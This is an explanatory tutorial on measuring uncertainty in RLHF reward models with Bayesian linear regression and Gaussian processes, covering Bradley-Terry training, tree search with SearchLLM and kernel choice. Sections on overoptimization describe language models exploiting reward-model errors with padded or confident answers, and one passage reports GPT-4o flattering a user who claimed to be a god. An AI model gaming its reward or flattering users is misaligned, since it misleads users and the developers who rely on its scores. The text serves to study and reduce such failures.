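# Gaussian processes and Bayesian linear regression for measuring uncertainty in learned reward models

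## Reward models and the uncertainty in their scores

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt x and a language model's response y and returns a score r(x, y), which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure for making language models more helpful, needs far more judgments than people could supply, so developers use reward models in place of human judges. The score comes without a margin of error, though, and it is least reliable on responses unlike those in the training data.

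Bayesian linear regression and Gaussian processes are closely related statistical methods that can estimate the uncertainty in a reward model's scores. Both give each score a variance, which is larger the less the response resembles the training examples. A developer can use the variance to discount a high score that rests on little evidence, or to decide which responses people should judge next.

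### Building a reward model

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes the usual construction. It starts from a pretrained language model, the backbone, which processes the prompt and response together as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The backbone's internal state at the last token is a vector, often of several thousand numbers. This vector is the embedding, φ(x, y), and d denotes its length. A small final layer, the head, multiplies each entry of the embedding by a weight and adds up the results:

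r(x, y) = wᵀφ(x, y)

The head has only d weights, while the backbone has hundreds of millions or billions. Probability calculations therefore require the least computation in the head, and many Bayesian methods for reward models apply them only there.

The training data usually consist of choices. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To connect choices with scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every item has a positive strength, and that the chance of one item beating another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is e raised to its score, the formula becomes

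P(y preferred to y′) = logistic(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training then adjusts the weights to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the annotator chose y⁺ and rejected y⁻, the loss is

−log logistic(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

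The loss is about 0.05 when the chosen response scores three points higher than the rejected one and about 3.05 when it scores three points lower, so the largest corrections come from pairs that the model ranks confidently but wrongly.

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding five points to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, so a score of 8 has no meaning on its own. One reward model can therefore score every response five points higher than another and still predict the same choices. The uncertainty that matters is in the differences between responses' scores.

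### Selecting and training with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model's weights unchanged but shifts the distribution of responses that users see, and the shift grows with n. Researchers measure the shift with the KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives the divergence for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n. Even with 12,500 samples per prompt, it is only about 8.4.

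Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, write the standard objective as a trade-off: maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the language model in training, π₀ is a fixed reference copy, usually the model before this training, and β sets the price of moving away from it.

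Both uses search for the maximum of an imperfect function. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model has overrated it, and a wider search finds more of both. Reward overoptimization occurs when further optimization keeps raising the score while true quality stalls or falls. To measure this effect without paying for human labels at every step, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, then tracked the gold score while optimizing the proxy. The gold score first rose with the proxy score and then declined, under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

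The same effect appears on mathematics problems, where answers can be checked without a gold model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used a reward model to choose among them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a harder reasoning benchmark, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to atypical responses, which are more numerous in larger samples and sometimes get high scores because of accidental correlations that the reward model picked up in training.

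Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. Under overoptimization, the language model earns higher scores even on new prompts, but the scores no longer reflect what users want. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

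An imperfect reward model need not do any harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, in which the score equals true quality plus a constant, so every score is wrong but best-of-n still picks the best response. Errors do harm when they differ between responses and push the wrong ones to the top. A variance helps against overoptimization only if it tends to be large on those responses.

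More training data would also help, but labels are expensive and their returns diminish quickly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives that the true improvement a reward model can support grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, this law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. If K is not the limiting factor, going from ten thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 22%. The derivation assumes that the pairs are picked without any information about their rewards, so it does not show how much choosing better pairs could add. Choosing well requires some estimate of which labels would be most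 informative, which a reward score alone does not provide.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how reward scores without a margin of error can mislead training. The prompt asks for a "brief and practical tip". One response gives a short, useful tip and scores 8.0. Another, padded with bold type and buzzwords despite the request for brevity, scores 20.0. The example uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the mean score of all responses to the same prompt and dividing by their standard deviation. The four responses have a mean score of 9.0. The useful tip gets an advantage of −0.15 and the padded response gets +1.66, so the update makes the useful tip less likely and the padded response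 more likely.

Pan and colleagues describe the padded response as atypical and hard to judge. If the training data contained few comparisons involving such text, the score of 20.0 is an extrapolation, and a modest number of new labels on similar pairs would probably lower it. This kind of uncertainty, which comes from limited data and can be reduced with more, is called epistemic.

Suppose a user asks for an opening line for a wedding speech. One response is a joke and the other is a warm sentence about the couple. Both are well written, and half of all annotators prefer the joke. A thousand more labels would help estimate the 50% more precisely, but they would not make the next annotator's choice easier to predict. This randomness in the labels themselves is called aleatoric uncertainty. Preference data contains a good deal of it. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators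 at 60% to 75%.

A predicted probability cannot separate the two cases. Let Y be 1 if the annotator picks the first response and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of that choice under one particular setting of the model's weights. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, uses the standard decomposition:

Var(Y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)],

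where the variance and the average on the right run over all the settings of the weights that the data leave plausible. The first term is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. Suppose that half of the plausible settings give p = 0.95 and the other half p = 0.05. The overall prediction is 50% and the total variance is 0.25, of which about 0.20 is epistemic. If every plausible setting gives p = 0.5, as with the wedding speech, the prediction is again 50% and the total variance again 0.25, but none of it is epistemic. Money spent on labels would do far more good in the first case.

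Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward is a fixed function of the text, and only the annotator's choice is random. *RewardUQ* notes that any variance in the reward itself is then purely epistemic. Some researchers also add random noise to the reward, so their variances combine epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

Neither category covers labels that are consistently wrong. Lambert gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model affirmed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. Lambert observes that preference data can reinforce such behavior if they favor supportiveness over accuracy. More labels from the same source would reduce the epistemic uncertainty around the wrong value.

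### Prior, posterior and calibration

Ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights, while a Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over all possible settings. The distribution before any data is the prior, and the distribution after the data is the posterior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a setting is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed labels under that setting. Each setting gives its own score to a new response, and the variance of those scores under the posterior is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The plausible settings give similar scores to a response that resembles the training data, but their scores vary widely when the response's embedding points in a direction that the data never covered.

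Most of these methods rely on the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. A mean and a variance describe it completely, and about 95% of its probability lies within two standard deviations of the mean (one standard deviation is the square root of the variance). For a vector of weights, the mean is also a vector, and a covariance matrix replaces the variance. The usual prior for a linear head treats the weights as independent Gaussians with mean zero. A Gaussian process puts the distribution directly on the reward function, without a fixed list of weights.

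Whether the posterior has an exact formula depends on the form of the labels. If they are numeric scores, each equal to the true reward plus Gaussian noise, the posterior is exactly Gaussian, because the logarithm of the prior is a quadratic function of the weights and each label adds another quadratic term. A short matrix formula then gives the variance of any new score. If the labels are choices between two responses, each one adds the logarithm of a logistic function, which is not quadratic. The posterior then has no simple closed form, and practitioners have to approximate it. Gaussian processes also have an exact posterior for numeric scores with Gaussian noise and need an approximation for choices.

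A model with a single weight shows how numeric labels and comparisons differ. Suppose the weight's prior has mean 0 and variance 1. A numeric label of 1, for a response whose only feature equals 1 and with noise variance 1, gives a Gaussian posterior with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. If the label is instead a choice between two responses whose features differ by 1, the posterior is slightly skewed, with mean 0.41 and variance 0.83. The choice reduces the variance much less because it records only which response was better, not by how much. The Laplace approximation, which puts a Gaussian at the peak of the posterior and takes its width from the curvature there, gives a similar mean of 0.40 and variance of 0.81 for the choice, but it may not be as accurate for a head with thousands of weights.

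The usual alternative to these methods is to train an ensemble of several reward models from different random starting points and use their disagreement about a response's score as a measure of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* calls ensembles the predominant approach in RLHF. Coste and colleagues, who used five models at a time, were the first to test whether ensembles reduce overoptimization in language models.

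The variance can be wrong whichever method produces it. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities or intervals and observed frequencies. Across all comparisons where a calibrated model gives one response an 80% chance of being preferred, annotators should pick that response about 80% of the time, and 90% intervals should contain the true value about 90% of the time. Hahami and colleagues argue that the usual training data make calibration harder. An annotator who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure both record only their choice, so the loss treats them alike.

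Pan and colleagues distinguish between calibration on average, where intervals have the right coverage over a whole population of responses, and calibration for each individual response. A model can be calibrated on average even if its intervals are too wide on ordinary text and too narrow on strange text. This matters because a search for high scores tends to return strange text.

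## Exact variance from Bayesian linear regression: a tree-search example

With numeric labels, one matrix determines the variance that a linear head gives to any new score. Several approximate methods for larger models and for human choices start from this matrix.

### The posterior of a linear head

Suppose that each label equals the true reward plus noise:

r = wᵀφ + ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ². The usual prior on the head's weights is w ~ N(0, I/α), where I is the identity matrix and α is the prior precision, so each weight has variance 1/α. A large α means a strong prior belief that the weights are close to zero.

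By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the posterior is the logarithm of the prior plus that of the probability of the labels. For n labels it equals, apart from a constant,

−(α/2) wᵀw − (1/(2σ²)) Σᵢ (rᵢ − wᵀφᵢ)².

Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the n embeddings, and let R be the vector of the n labels. Multiplying out the squares and dropping the terms without w leaves

−½ wᵀ(αI + ΦᵀΦ/σ²)w + wᵀΦᵀR/σ².

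The matrix in parentheses is the precision matrix, A. A Gaussian with mean m and covariance A⁻¹ has the log density −½(w − m)ᵀA(w − m), which multiplies out to −½wᵀAw + wᵀAm plus a constant. The two expressions match if Am = ΦᵀR/σ². The posterior is therefore a Gaussian with covariance A⁻¹, where

A = αI + ΦᵀΦ/σ² and m = A⁻¹ΦᵀR/σ².

This technique is called completing the square. Rasmussen and Williams (2006) use it in *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook on Gaussian processes, to derive the same result for any Gaussian prior with mean zero. They also note that m is the ridge regression solution, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. A developer who has trained a head with ridge regression already has the posterior mean and needs only A⁻¹ to get the uncertainty.

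The reward of a new response is wᵀφ. Under the posterior it has mean mᵀφ and variance

v(φ) = φᵀA⁻¹φ.

This variance is purely epistemic. A new label for the same response would have variance v(φ) + σ², because label noise adds σ².

### An example in two dimensions

With two-entry embeddings, α = 1 and σ² = 0.25, every embedding of unit length has variance 1 before any data. Suppose a response with embedding (1, 0) then receives a reward of 1. ΦᵀΦ/σ² is diag(4, 0), so A = diag(5, 1) and A⁻¹ = diag(0.2, 1). The posterior mean is (0.8, 0), so the predicted reward for this response rises from the prior guess of 0 to 0.8.

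The variance has fallen from 1 to 0.2 along (1, 0). Along (0, 1) it is still 1, because the label carried no information about the second weight. Along the diagonal between them, it is 0.6. A straight-line fit shows the same pattern. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Bayesian regression* plot a dozen plausible lines through a few data points, and the lines spread apart farther from the data.

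A second label would change A to A + φφᵀ/σ², where φ is the new embedding. Inverting the whole matrix again would be wasteful, and the Sherman-Morrison formula avoids it. To derive the formula, take any vector b and look for the vector z that solves

(A + φφᵀ/σ²)z = b.

Write s for the number φᵀz. Then Az = b − φs/σ², and so z = A⁻¹b − A⁻¹φ s/σ². Multiplying both sides by φᵀ gives s = φᵀA⁻¹b − v(φ)s/σ², an equation in ordinary numbers with the solution s = σ²φᵀA⁻¹b/(σ² + v(φ)). Putting s back into the expression for z gives

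z = [A⁻¹ − A⁻¹φφᵀA⁻¹/(σ² + v(φ))] b.

This holds for every b, so the matrix in square brackets is the new inverse.

Suppose the second label belongs to a response with embedding (0.8, 0.6). Then A⁻¹φ = (0.16, 0.6), v(φ) = 0.488, and the denominator is 0.738. The lower right entry of A⁻¹ falls from 1 to 1 − 0.36/0.738, or about 0.51.

| Embedding | No data | After a label at (1, 0) | After another at (0.8, 0.6) |
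|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Diagonal (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The variance along (0, 1) has halved, although nobody has labeled a response there. In general, a label at φ reduces the variance at another embedding ψ by (ψᵀA⁻¹φ)²/(σ² + v(φ)). Here ψᵀA⁻¹φ is the posterior covariance between the two rewards, so a label reduces uncertainty about another response to the extent that their rewards vary together. A second label at (1, 0) would have left the variance along (0, 1) at 1.

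The same matrix gives the variance of the difference between two rewards, v(φ₁ − φ₂). For the two labeled responses this is about 0.22, less than the sum of their separate variances, 0.33, because part of the error is common to both scores and cancels.

### Rewards, length and cost

The observed rewards appear in the formula for m but not in the formula for A. The mean weights would have been (0.66, −0.52) if the second response had received a reward of 0, and (0.88, 0.29) if it had received a reward of 1. The variances in the table would be the same with either reward, or even with a reward of −100. The variance depends only on the inputs, which Rasmussen and Williams describe as a property of the Gaussian distribution.

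A developer can therefore calculate how much a label would reduce the uncertainty before paying for it. But the variance also shrinks by the same amount when the rewards contradict the model. Two responses with the same embedding (1, 0) might receive rewards of 10 and −10, which is extremely unlikely if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance along (1, 0) would still fall from 1 to 0.11. The formula is exact only if the true reward is a linear function of the embedding and α and σ² are right. Developers often estimate α and σ² from the data, so the rewards affect the variance indirectly. A poor fit raises the estimate of σ², which increases the variance everywhere, not just where the fit is poor.

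The variance also grows with the length of the embedding, and doubling φ multiplies v(φ) by four. After the first label in the example, the embedding (3, 0) has variance 1.8, more than the 1.0 of (0, 1), although (3, 0) points in the direction that the label covered. This makes sense for a linear model, because an error in a weight matters more when it multiplies a larger number. But the length of a language model's embedding may reflect features of the text that have little to do with how familiar the text is. Scaling all embeddings to length 1 removes the effect, along with any useful information in the length.

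The Sherman-Morrison update and the calculation of one variance each take a number of operations proportional to d², while a full inversion takes a number proportional to d³. For an embedding with d = 4,096 entries, d² is about 17 million and d³ is about 69 billion. The exact variance is therefore fast enough to recompute after every observation, even during a search.

### Upper-confidence exploration in SearchLLM

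A language model can solve a mathematics problem by exploring a tree of partial solutions. The root is the question, each branch adds a reasoning step, and each complete path is a candidate solution. At each step, the search algorithm selects a partial solution to extend. If it always selects the one the reward model scores highest, an early scoring error can keep it in the wrong part of the tree.

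Upper-confidence rules address this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. They pick the option with the highest value of

estimated reward + λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets the price of exploring. An uncertain option may turn out to be good, and if it is not, the resulting observation lowers its estimate or its uncertainty and the rule moves on. The sign is the opposite of the one that guards against reward overoptimization, where a developer would subtract the uncertainty from the score. Adding it makes sense when mistakes are cheap and the program can learn from them.

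Tree search usually measures uncertainty by counting visits. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) applies Monte Carlo tree search to language models with an exploration term that is larger for steps the search has visited less often. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines visit counts with the value a reward model gives each step. Counting treats all steps as unrelated. If the language model writes the same step in two wordings, the search gives the second wording a full exploration bonus even after exploring the first.

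Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, replace the count with the variance from Bayesian linear regression. Their paper is mainly about a training method that keeps a model's solutions diverse, and the search algorithm, SearchLLM, appears in an appendix. It gives each partial solution n the value

f(n) = r(n) + λ√(φ(n)ᵀA⁻¹φ(n) + σ²),

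where r(n) is the score from a reward model and the rows of Φ, from which A is built, are the embeddings of the steps that the search has already expanded. Li and colleagues call this a Gaussian process parametrization, since a linear model with Gaussian weights is a Gaussian process with a particularly simple kernel.

Each round of the search selects the s partial solutions with the highest f and uses the language model to generate k possible next steps for each. It then keeps the s resulting candidates with the highest f. The search ends when all s are complete solutions, and it returns the one with the highest f. Unlike the method of Hao and colleagues, it doesn't need to complete a partial solution to estimate its value.

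This variance includes visit counting as a special case. If every step had its own one-hot embedding, n visits to a step would reduce its variance to 1/(α + n/σ²), and the standard deviation would shrink roughly as 1/√n. With real embeddings, expanding one step also reduces the bonus of similar steps.

In the two-dimensional example, after the label at (1, 0), a step there has an estimated reward of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.45, while a step at (0, 1) has an estimated reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The search chooses the unexplored step once λ exceeds about 1.45. SearchLLM also includes σ² under the square root, which reduces the difference between the bonuses for familiar and unfamiliar steps and raises this threshold to about 1.79. Exploration cannot reduce σ², so there is little reason to include it in an exploration bonus.

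### A score and a variance from different models

In the derivation, m and A⁻¹ describe the same posterior, but SearchLLM uses only A⁻¹. It can do this because the variance does not depend on the rewards, so the program can update A after each expansion without fitting w. Its scores come from a separate neural network, which Li and colleagues trained to rank steps from reference solutions above steps sampled from the language model.

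The variance therefore measures how much a step differs from those already in the current search, not how uncertain the reward model's score is, because A contains only the steps of that search and not the solutions used to train the reward model. A routine calculation that resembles thousands of training examples gets a large bonus if the search has not yet tried anything like it, while a step unlike anything in the training data gets a small bonus if the search has just expanded a similar one.

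The argument for upper-confidence rules is also weaker here. Expanding a step allows the search to score what comes after it, but doesn't produce a true reward that could correct the reward model. If the network overrates some kind of step, its variance shrinks as the search proceeds, but the inflated score remains. The bonus is better understood as a reward for novelty within one search.

### Results against majority voting

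Li and colleagues compared SearchLLM with self-consistency, a much simpler method that has the language model write ten solutions and takes the most common final answer. They used language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a single step-by-step solution as the baseline.

| Test set | Single solution | Majority vote | SearchLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 87.4 | 83.0 |
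| MATH | 72.8 | 76.2 | 77.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 23.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| MATH500 | 74.6 | 84.4 | 80.0 |
| Minerva Math | 36.4 | 41.9 | 47.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 40.4 | 52.1 | 49.3 |
| s1K evaluation set | 34.6 | 46.1 | 44.6 |

SearchLLM beat the single solution on all eight sets but beat the majority vote on only four. Two of those four wins were on sets from the AIME, a high-school competition, and each was a lead of two problems out of 30. SearchLLM was 1.3 points ahead of the majority vote on MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, but 4.4 points behind on MATH500, which consists of 500 problems of the same kind. The experiments used different reward models and different versions of the language model, so the advantage may depend more on these details than on the type of problem.

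Li and colleagues conclude that SearchLLM performs worse than majority voting, and they attribute this to the reward model. Scoring individual steps is harder than scoring finished solutions, and they had the resources only for reward models of up to 3 billion parameters. The training data may also have weakened the reward model, because the procedure treats every step sampled from the language model as a negative example, including the correct ones.

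The explanation is plausible, but no experiment tests it. Li and colleagues report no run with λ = 0, which would show what the search achieves without the variance, and no run that replaces the variance with visit counts. They vary a coefficient α, but it controls the diversity term in their training method and is unrelated to the prior precision. The gains over a single solution could come entirely from the reward model and the tree, and the losses to majority voting could come from either term of f.

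### Similar steps and the variance on its own

Other experiments give some idea of what the variance could contribute. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solve GSM8K problems by tree search. They embedded the continuations it sampled from each partial solution. Most pairs of continuations from the same partial solution had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

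With embeddings of length 1 and the example's α and σ², expanding one step reduces its own variance to 0.20. A step with a similarity of 0.95 to it then has variance 0.28, and an unrelated step still has variance 1. In SearchLLM's formula, the bonuses of the two similar steps would differ by only about 0.06λ, so the choice between them would depend almost entirely on the reward model's scores. Huang and colleagues embedded whole continuations with a separate text encoder, and single steps may be more varied. A small difference is not necessarily a fault, since near-copies deserve nearly the same bonus. However, similarity only partly predicted the number of distinct final answers, with an average correlation close to −0.5.

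Huang and colleagues use this similarity differently. Their method chooses steps by score and uses the spread of the candidates' embeddings only to decide how many to expand. On GSM8K, with the same Llama model and a reward model for individual steps, it cut the tokens used by Monte Carlo tree search by 31%, while accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.3%.

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest test of the variance itself, because it uses the variance without a reward score. Its method, RepExp, draws a large pool of complete responses to a prompt, picks one at random, and then repeatedly adds the response with the largest φᵀA⁻¹φ given those already chosen, with σ² = 1. A Sherman-Morrison update adjusts A⁻¹ after each choice. The embedding is the average of the language model's final-layer states over all tokens, compressed to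 512 numbers by a random projection. Tuyls and colleagues counted how many responses a checker had to examine before it found a correct one, and compared this with the count for random selection from the same pool.

For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, RepExp improved this measure of efficiency by more than 50% on GSM8K, MATH, a programming benchmark and an arithmetic puzzle. The gains were largest on the hardest questions. Weaker models gained nothing or did worse, which Tuyls and colleagues had expected because the method relies on the model's own embeddings. The gain also disappeared when they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, which makes the output more random. They suspect that the responses looked novel because they had become less coherent. The formula cannot distinguish nonsense from a new idea, since either can produce a large variance.

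RepExp succeeds if any of the selected responses is correct, because the checker recognizes the right answer. SearchLLM, by contrast, has to use a learned score to choose the one solution it returns, so a wider search also exposes it to overoptimization. Tuyls and colleagues also added the variance to the reward as a bonus during reinforcement learning, again with answers that a program could check. On the 2024 AIME, 80 samples from the resulting model were as likely to include a correct answer as 256 samples from a model trained without the bonus. They leave open how to encourage exploration when no program can check the answers, without also encouraging the model to exploit errors in the reward.

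## Gaussian processes and kernels over text embeddings: scoring passages

The variance of a Bayesian linear head depends mostly on which directions of the embedding space the training labels cover. With enough labels along a direction, the variance along it can be small even at points far from every training example. A Gaussian process can make the variance depend on distance from the training examples instead. Its kernel determines how much knowing the reward of one text reduces uncertainty about the reward of another.

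### The predictive mean and variance

A Gaussian process treats the reward at each embedding φ as a random variable and assumes that the rewards at any finite set of embeddings are jointly Gaussian. A mean function, usually zero, and a kernel define the whole distribution. The kernel k(φ, φ′) is the prior covariance between the rewards at φ and φ′, so k(φ, φ) is the prior variance at φ.

Take a single label r₁ at φ₁. The label has variance k(φ₁, φ₁) + σ², because it contains noise, and its covariance with the reward at φ is k(φ, φ₁). For two jointly Gaussian variables, observing one reduces the variance of the other by the squared covariance divided by the variance of the observed one. What remains is

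k(φ, φ) − k(φ, φ₁)²/(k(φ₁, φ₁) + σ²).

With n labels, matrices replace the numbers. Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, let k without arguments be the vector of kernel values between φ and each training input, and let R again be the vector of labels. Then

mean = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹R

variance = k(φ, φ) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k.

The first term of the variance is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is the part the labels remove. The vector k is large if the training inputs are relevant to φ. The matrix K + σ²I is the covariance of the labels. Its inverse discounts labels that are noisy or repeat one another, so ten labels on near-copies of a text reduce the variance at a new text less than ten labels on different, equally relevant texts would. As with the linear head, the variance is epistemic, and the rewards R appear only in the mean.

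### Linear regression as a special case

If the reward is wᵀφ and the weights have the prior N(0, I/α), the covariance between the rewards at φ and φ′ is φᵀφ′/α. A Gaussian process with this linear kernel has the same prior over rewards as Bayesian linear regression, and therefore the same posterior. The formulas for the posterior look different but are algebraically equivalent.

With the linear kernel, K = ΦΦᵀ/α and k = Φφ/α. Write M for K + σ²I. Multiplying the precision matrix A = αI + ΦᵀΦ/σ² by Φᵀ gives

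AΦᵀ = αΦᵀ + ΦᵀΦΦᵀ/σ² = (α/σ²)ΦᵀM,

and so ΦᵀM⁻¹ = (α/σ²)A⁻¹Φᵀ. Putting this into the predictive mean gives φᵀA⁻¹ΦᵀR/σ², which is φᵀm. The predictive variance becomes

φᵀ[I/α − A⁻¹ΦᵀΦ/(ασ²)]φ.

Since ΦᵀΦ/σ² = A − αI, the matrix in brackets is A⁻¹. In the earlier example with α = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the variance at (0.8, 0.6) was 0.488 after a label at (1, 0). The kernel formula gives the same value, 1 − 0.8²/1.25 = 0.488.

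The choice between the two forms depends partly on how much computation each needs. A has d rows and K has n, so with 50 labels and a 4,096-entry embedding, the kernel form needs much less. With a very large training set, the kernel matrix becomes too large and the form that uses A needs less.

### Kernels and the length scale

Other kernels define similarity differently. In the table, D is the distance between two embeddings, ‖φ − φ′‖, and ℓ is the length scale.

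| Kernel | k(φ, φ′) |
|---|---|
| Linear | φᵀφ′/α |
| Cosine | φᵀφ′/(‖φ‖ ‖φ′‖) |
| Radial basis function (RBF) | exp(−D²/(2ℓ²)) |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | (1 + √3 D/ℓ) exp(−√3 D/ℓ) |
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | exp(−D/ℓ) |

The linear kernel depends on the direction and length of the embeddings, while the cosine kernel depends only on their direction. The RBF and Matérn kernels depend only on the distance between embeddings. A short length scale lets the reward change quickly from text to text, and a long one makes each label informative about a wide neighborhood of texts. The Matérn family adds a smoothness parameter, ν. *Introduction To Gaussian Process Regression In Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2023) explains that ν = 1/2 gives the exponential kernel in the last row and that the kernel approaches the RBF kernel as ν goes to infinity. A small ν suits a reward that can change abruptly between similar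 texts.

Suppose there is one label, the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1. Under the RBF kernel, the variance at the labeled point is 1 − 1/1.1, or 0.09. One length scale away, the kernel value is e^(−1/2), or 0.61. Its square is 0.37, so the variance there is 1 − 0.37/1.1, or 0.67. The table continues the calculation.

| Distance from the label | RBF | Matérn, ν = 3/2 | Matérn, ν = 1/2 |
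|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| ℓ/2 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| ℓ | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 2ℓ | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

All three kernels agree at the label and at two length scales. They differ in between, where the rougher kernels lose confidence sooner.

The linear kernel can give a low variance even far from the labeled data, unlike the RBF kernel. Suppose ten labels all fall on the embedding (1, 0), again with noise variance 0.1, and a new response has the embedding (3, 0). With α = 1, the linear kernel gives it a variance of 9/101, or 0.09. The cosine kernel gives 0.01, because the two embeddings point the same way. The RBF kernel with ℓ = 1 gives 0.98, because the new response is two length scales from anything labeled. The linear kernel's variance is low because it assumes the reward at (3, 0) is exactly three times the reward at (1, 0). If this direction represents the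 amount of detail in an answer, the assumption fails once more detail stops helping, and an optimizer that keeps adding detail will reach that region.

A linear kernel also has only d weights to learn, so a training set with many times d varied labels can make the variance small almost everywhere, even if the reward isn't linear. Under an RBF kernel, the variance stays close to its prior value wherever there are no labels nearby.

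The RBF kernel also changes the mean. If the label in the one-point example is 1, the predicted reward is 0.91 at the labeled point, 0.55 one length scale away and 0.12 two away. Far from the data, the prediction returns to the prior mean. This is a cautious default only if the prior mean is a sensible guess for an unfamiliar response. If most labeled responses score between −5 and −3, a prior mean of zero gives unfamiliar responses a higher predicted reward than most labeled ones. Subtracting the average label before fitting avoids this.

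### Prompts, responses and long embeddings

A reward model takes a prompt and a response as input. The simplest choice is to embed them together, so that the backbone can represent whether the response answers the prompt. However, when the prompt is long, all the responses to it may have similar embeddings, as near-identical continuations do in tree search.

The alternative is to embed the prompt and the response separately and multiply two kernels:

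k((x, y), (x′, y′)) = k₁(x, x′) k₂(y, y′).

The product of a kernel on prompts and a kernel on responses is large only if both factors are. The response "Yes, that's safe" might follow a question about tap water or one about mixing bleach with ammonia. A kernel on responses alone would treat the two cases as identical. With the product kernel, a label on the first case affects the prediction for the second only to the extent that the questions are similar. If both factors are RBF kernels, the product is an RBF kernel on the two embeddings joined end to end, with a separate length scale for each part. A model using the product kernel can still assess whether a response fits its prompt only by comparison with labeled pairs.

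If every embedding is normalized to length 1, the squared distance between two embeddings is 2 − 2c, where c is their cosine similarity, and the RBF kernel becomes exp(−(1 − c)/ℓ²). This kernel depends only on c, like the cosine kernel, but its value falls off at a rate set by ℓ. With ℓ = 1, two unrelated texts with c = 0 still have a kernel value of 0.37. With ℓ = 0.3, their value is practically zero, while two texts with c = 0.95 have a value of 0.57.

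Another problem with long embeddings is that distances between points tend to become alike. Suppose all d entries are independent with variance 1. The squared distance between two random embeddings then has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d). For d = 4,096 this is about 8,192 ± 181, a spread of only 2%. If the length scale ℓ equals the typical distance, nearly every pair has a kernel value close to 0.61. If ℓ is a quarter of that, nearly every pair has a value of about 0.0003. In the first case almost all texts count as somewhat related, in the second almost all count as unrelated, and only near-copies have clearly higher values. Real embeddings are less extreme, because their entries are correlated and texts form clusters, but the length scale must still be chosen carefully. Projecting the embeddings onto fewer dimensions can also help.

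### Fitting the length scale

The usual way to choose ℓ is to maximize the marginal likelihood. This is the probability density of the observed labels, averaged over all the reward functions that the prior allows. For a Gaussian process its logarithm has a formula:

log p(R) = −½ Rᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹R − ½ log det(K + σ²I) − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term penalizes settings under which the observed labels would be surprising. The second, which contains the determinant of the matrix, penalizes flexible settings that spread their probability over many possible sets of labels. *Machine Learning* (2025) describes how an optimizer can follow the gradient of this function to find good settings.

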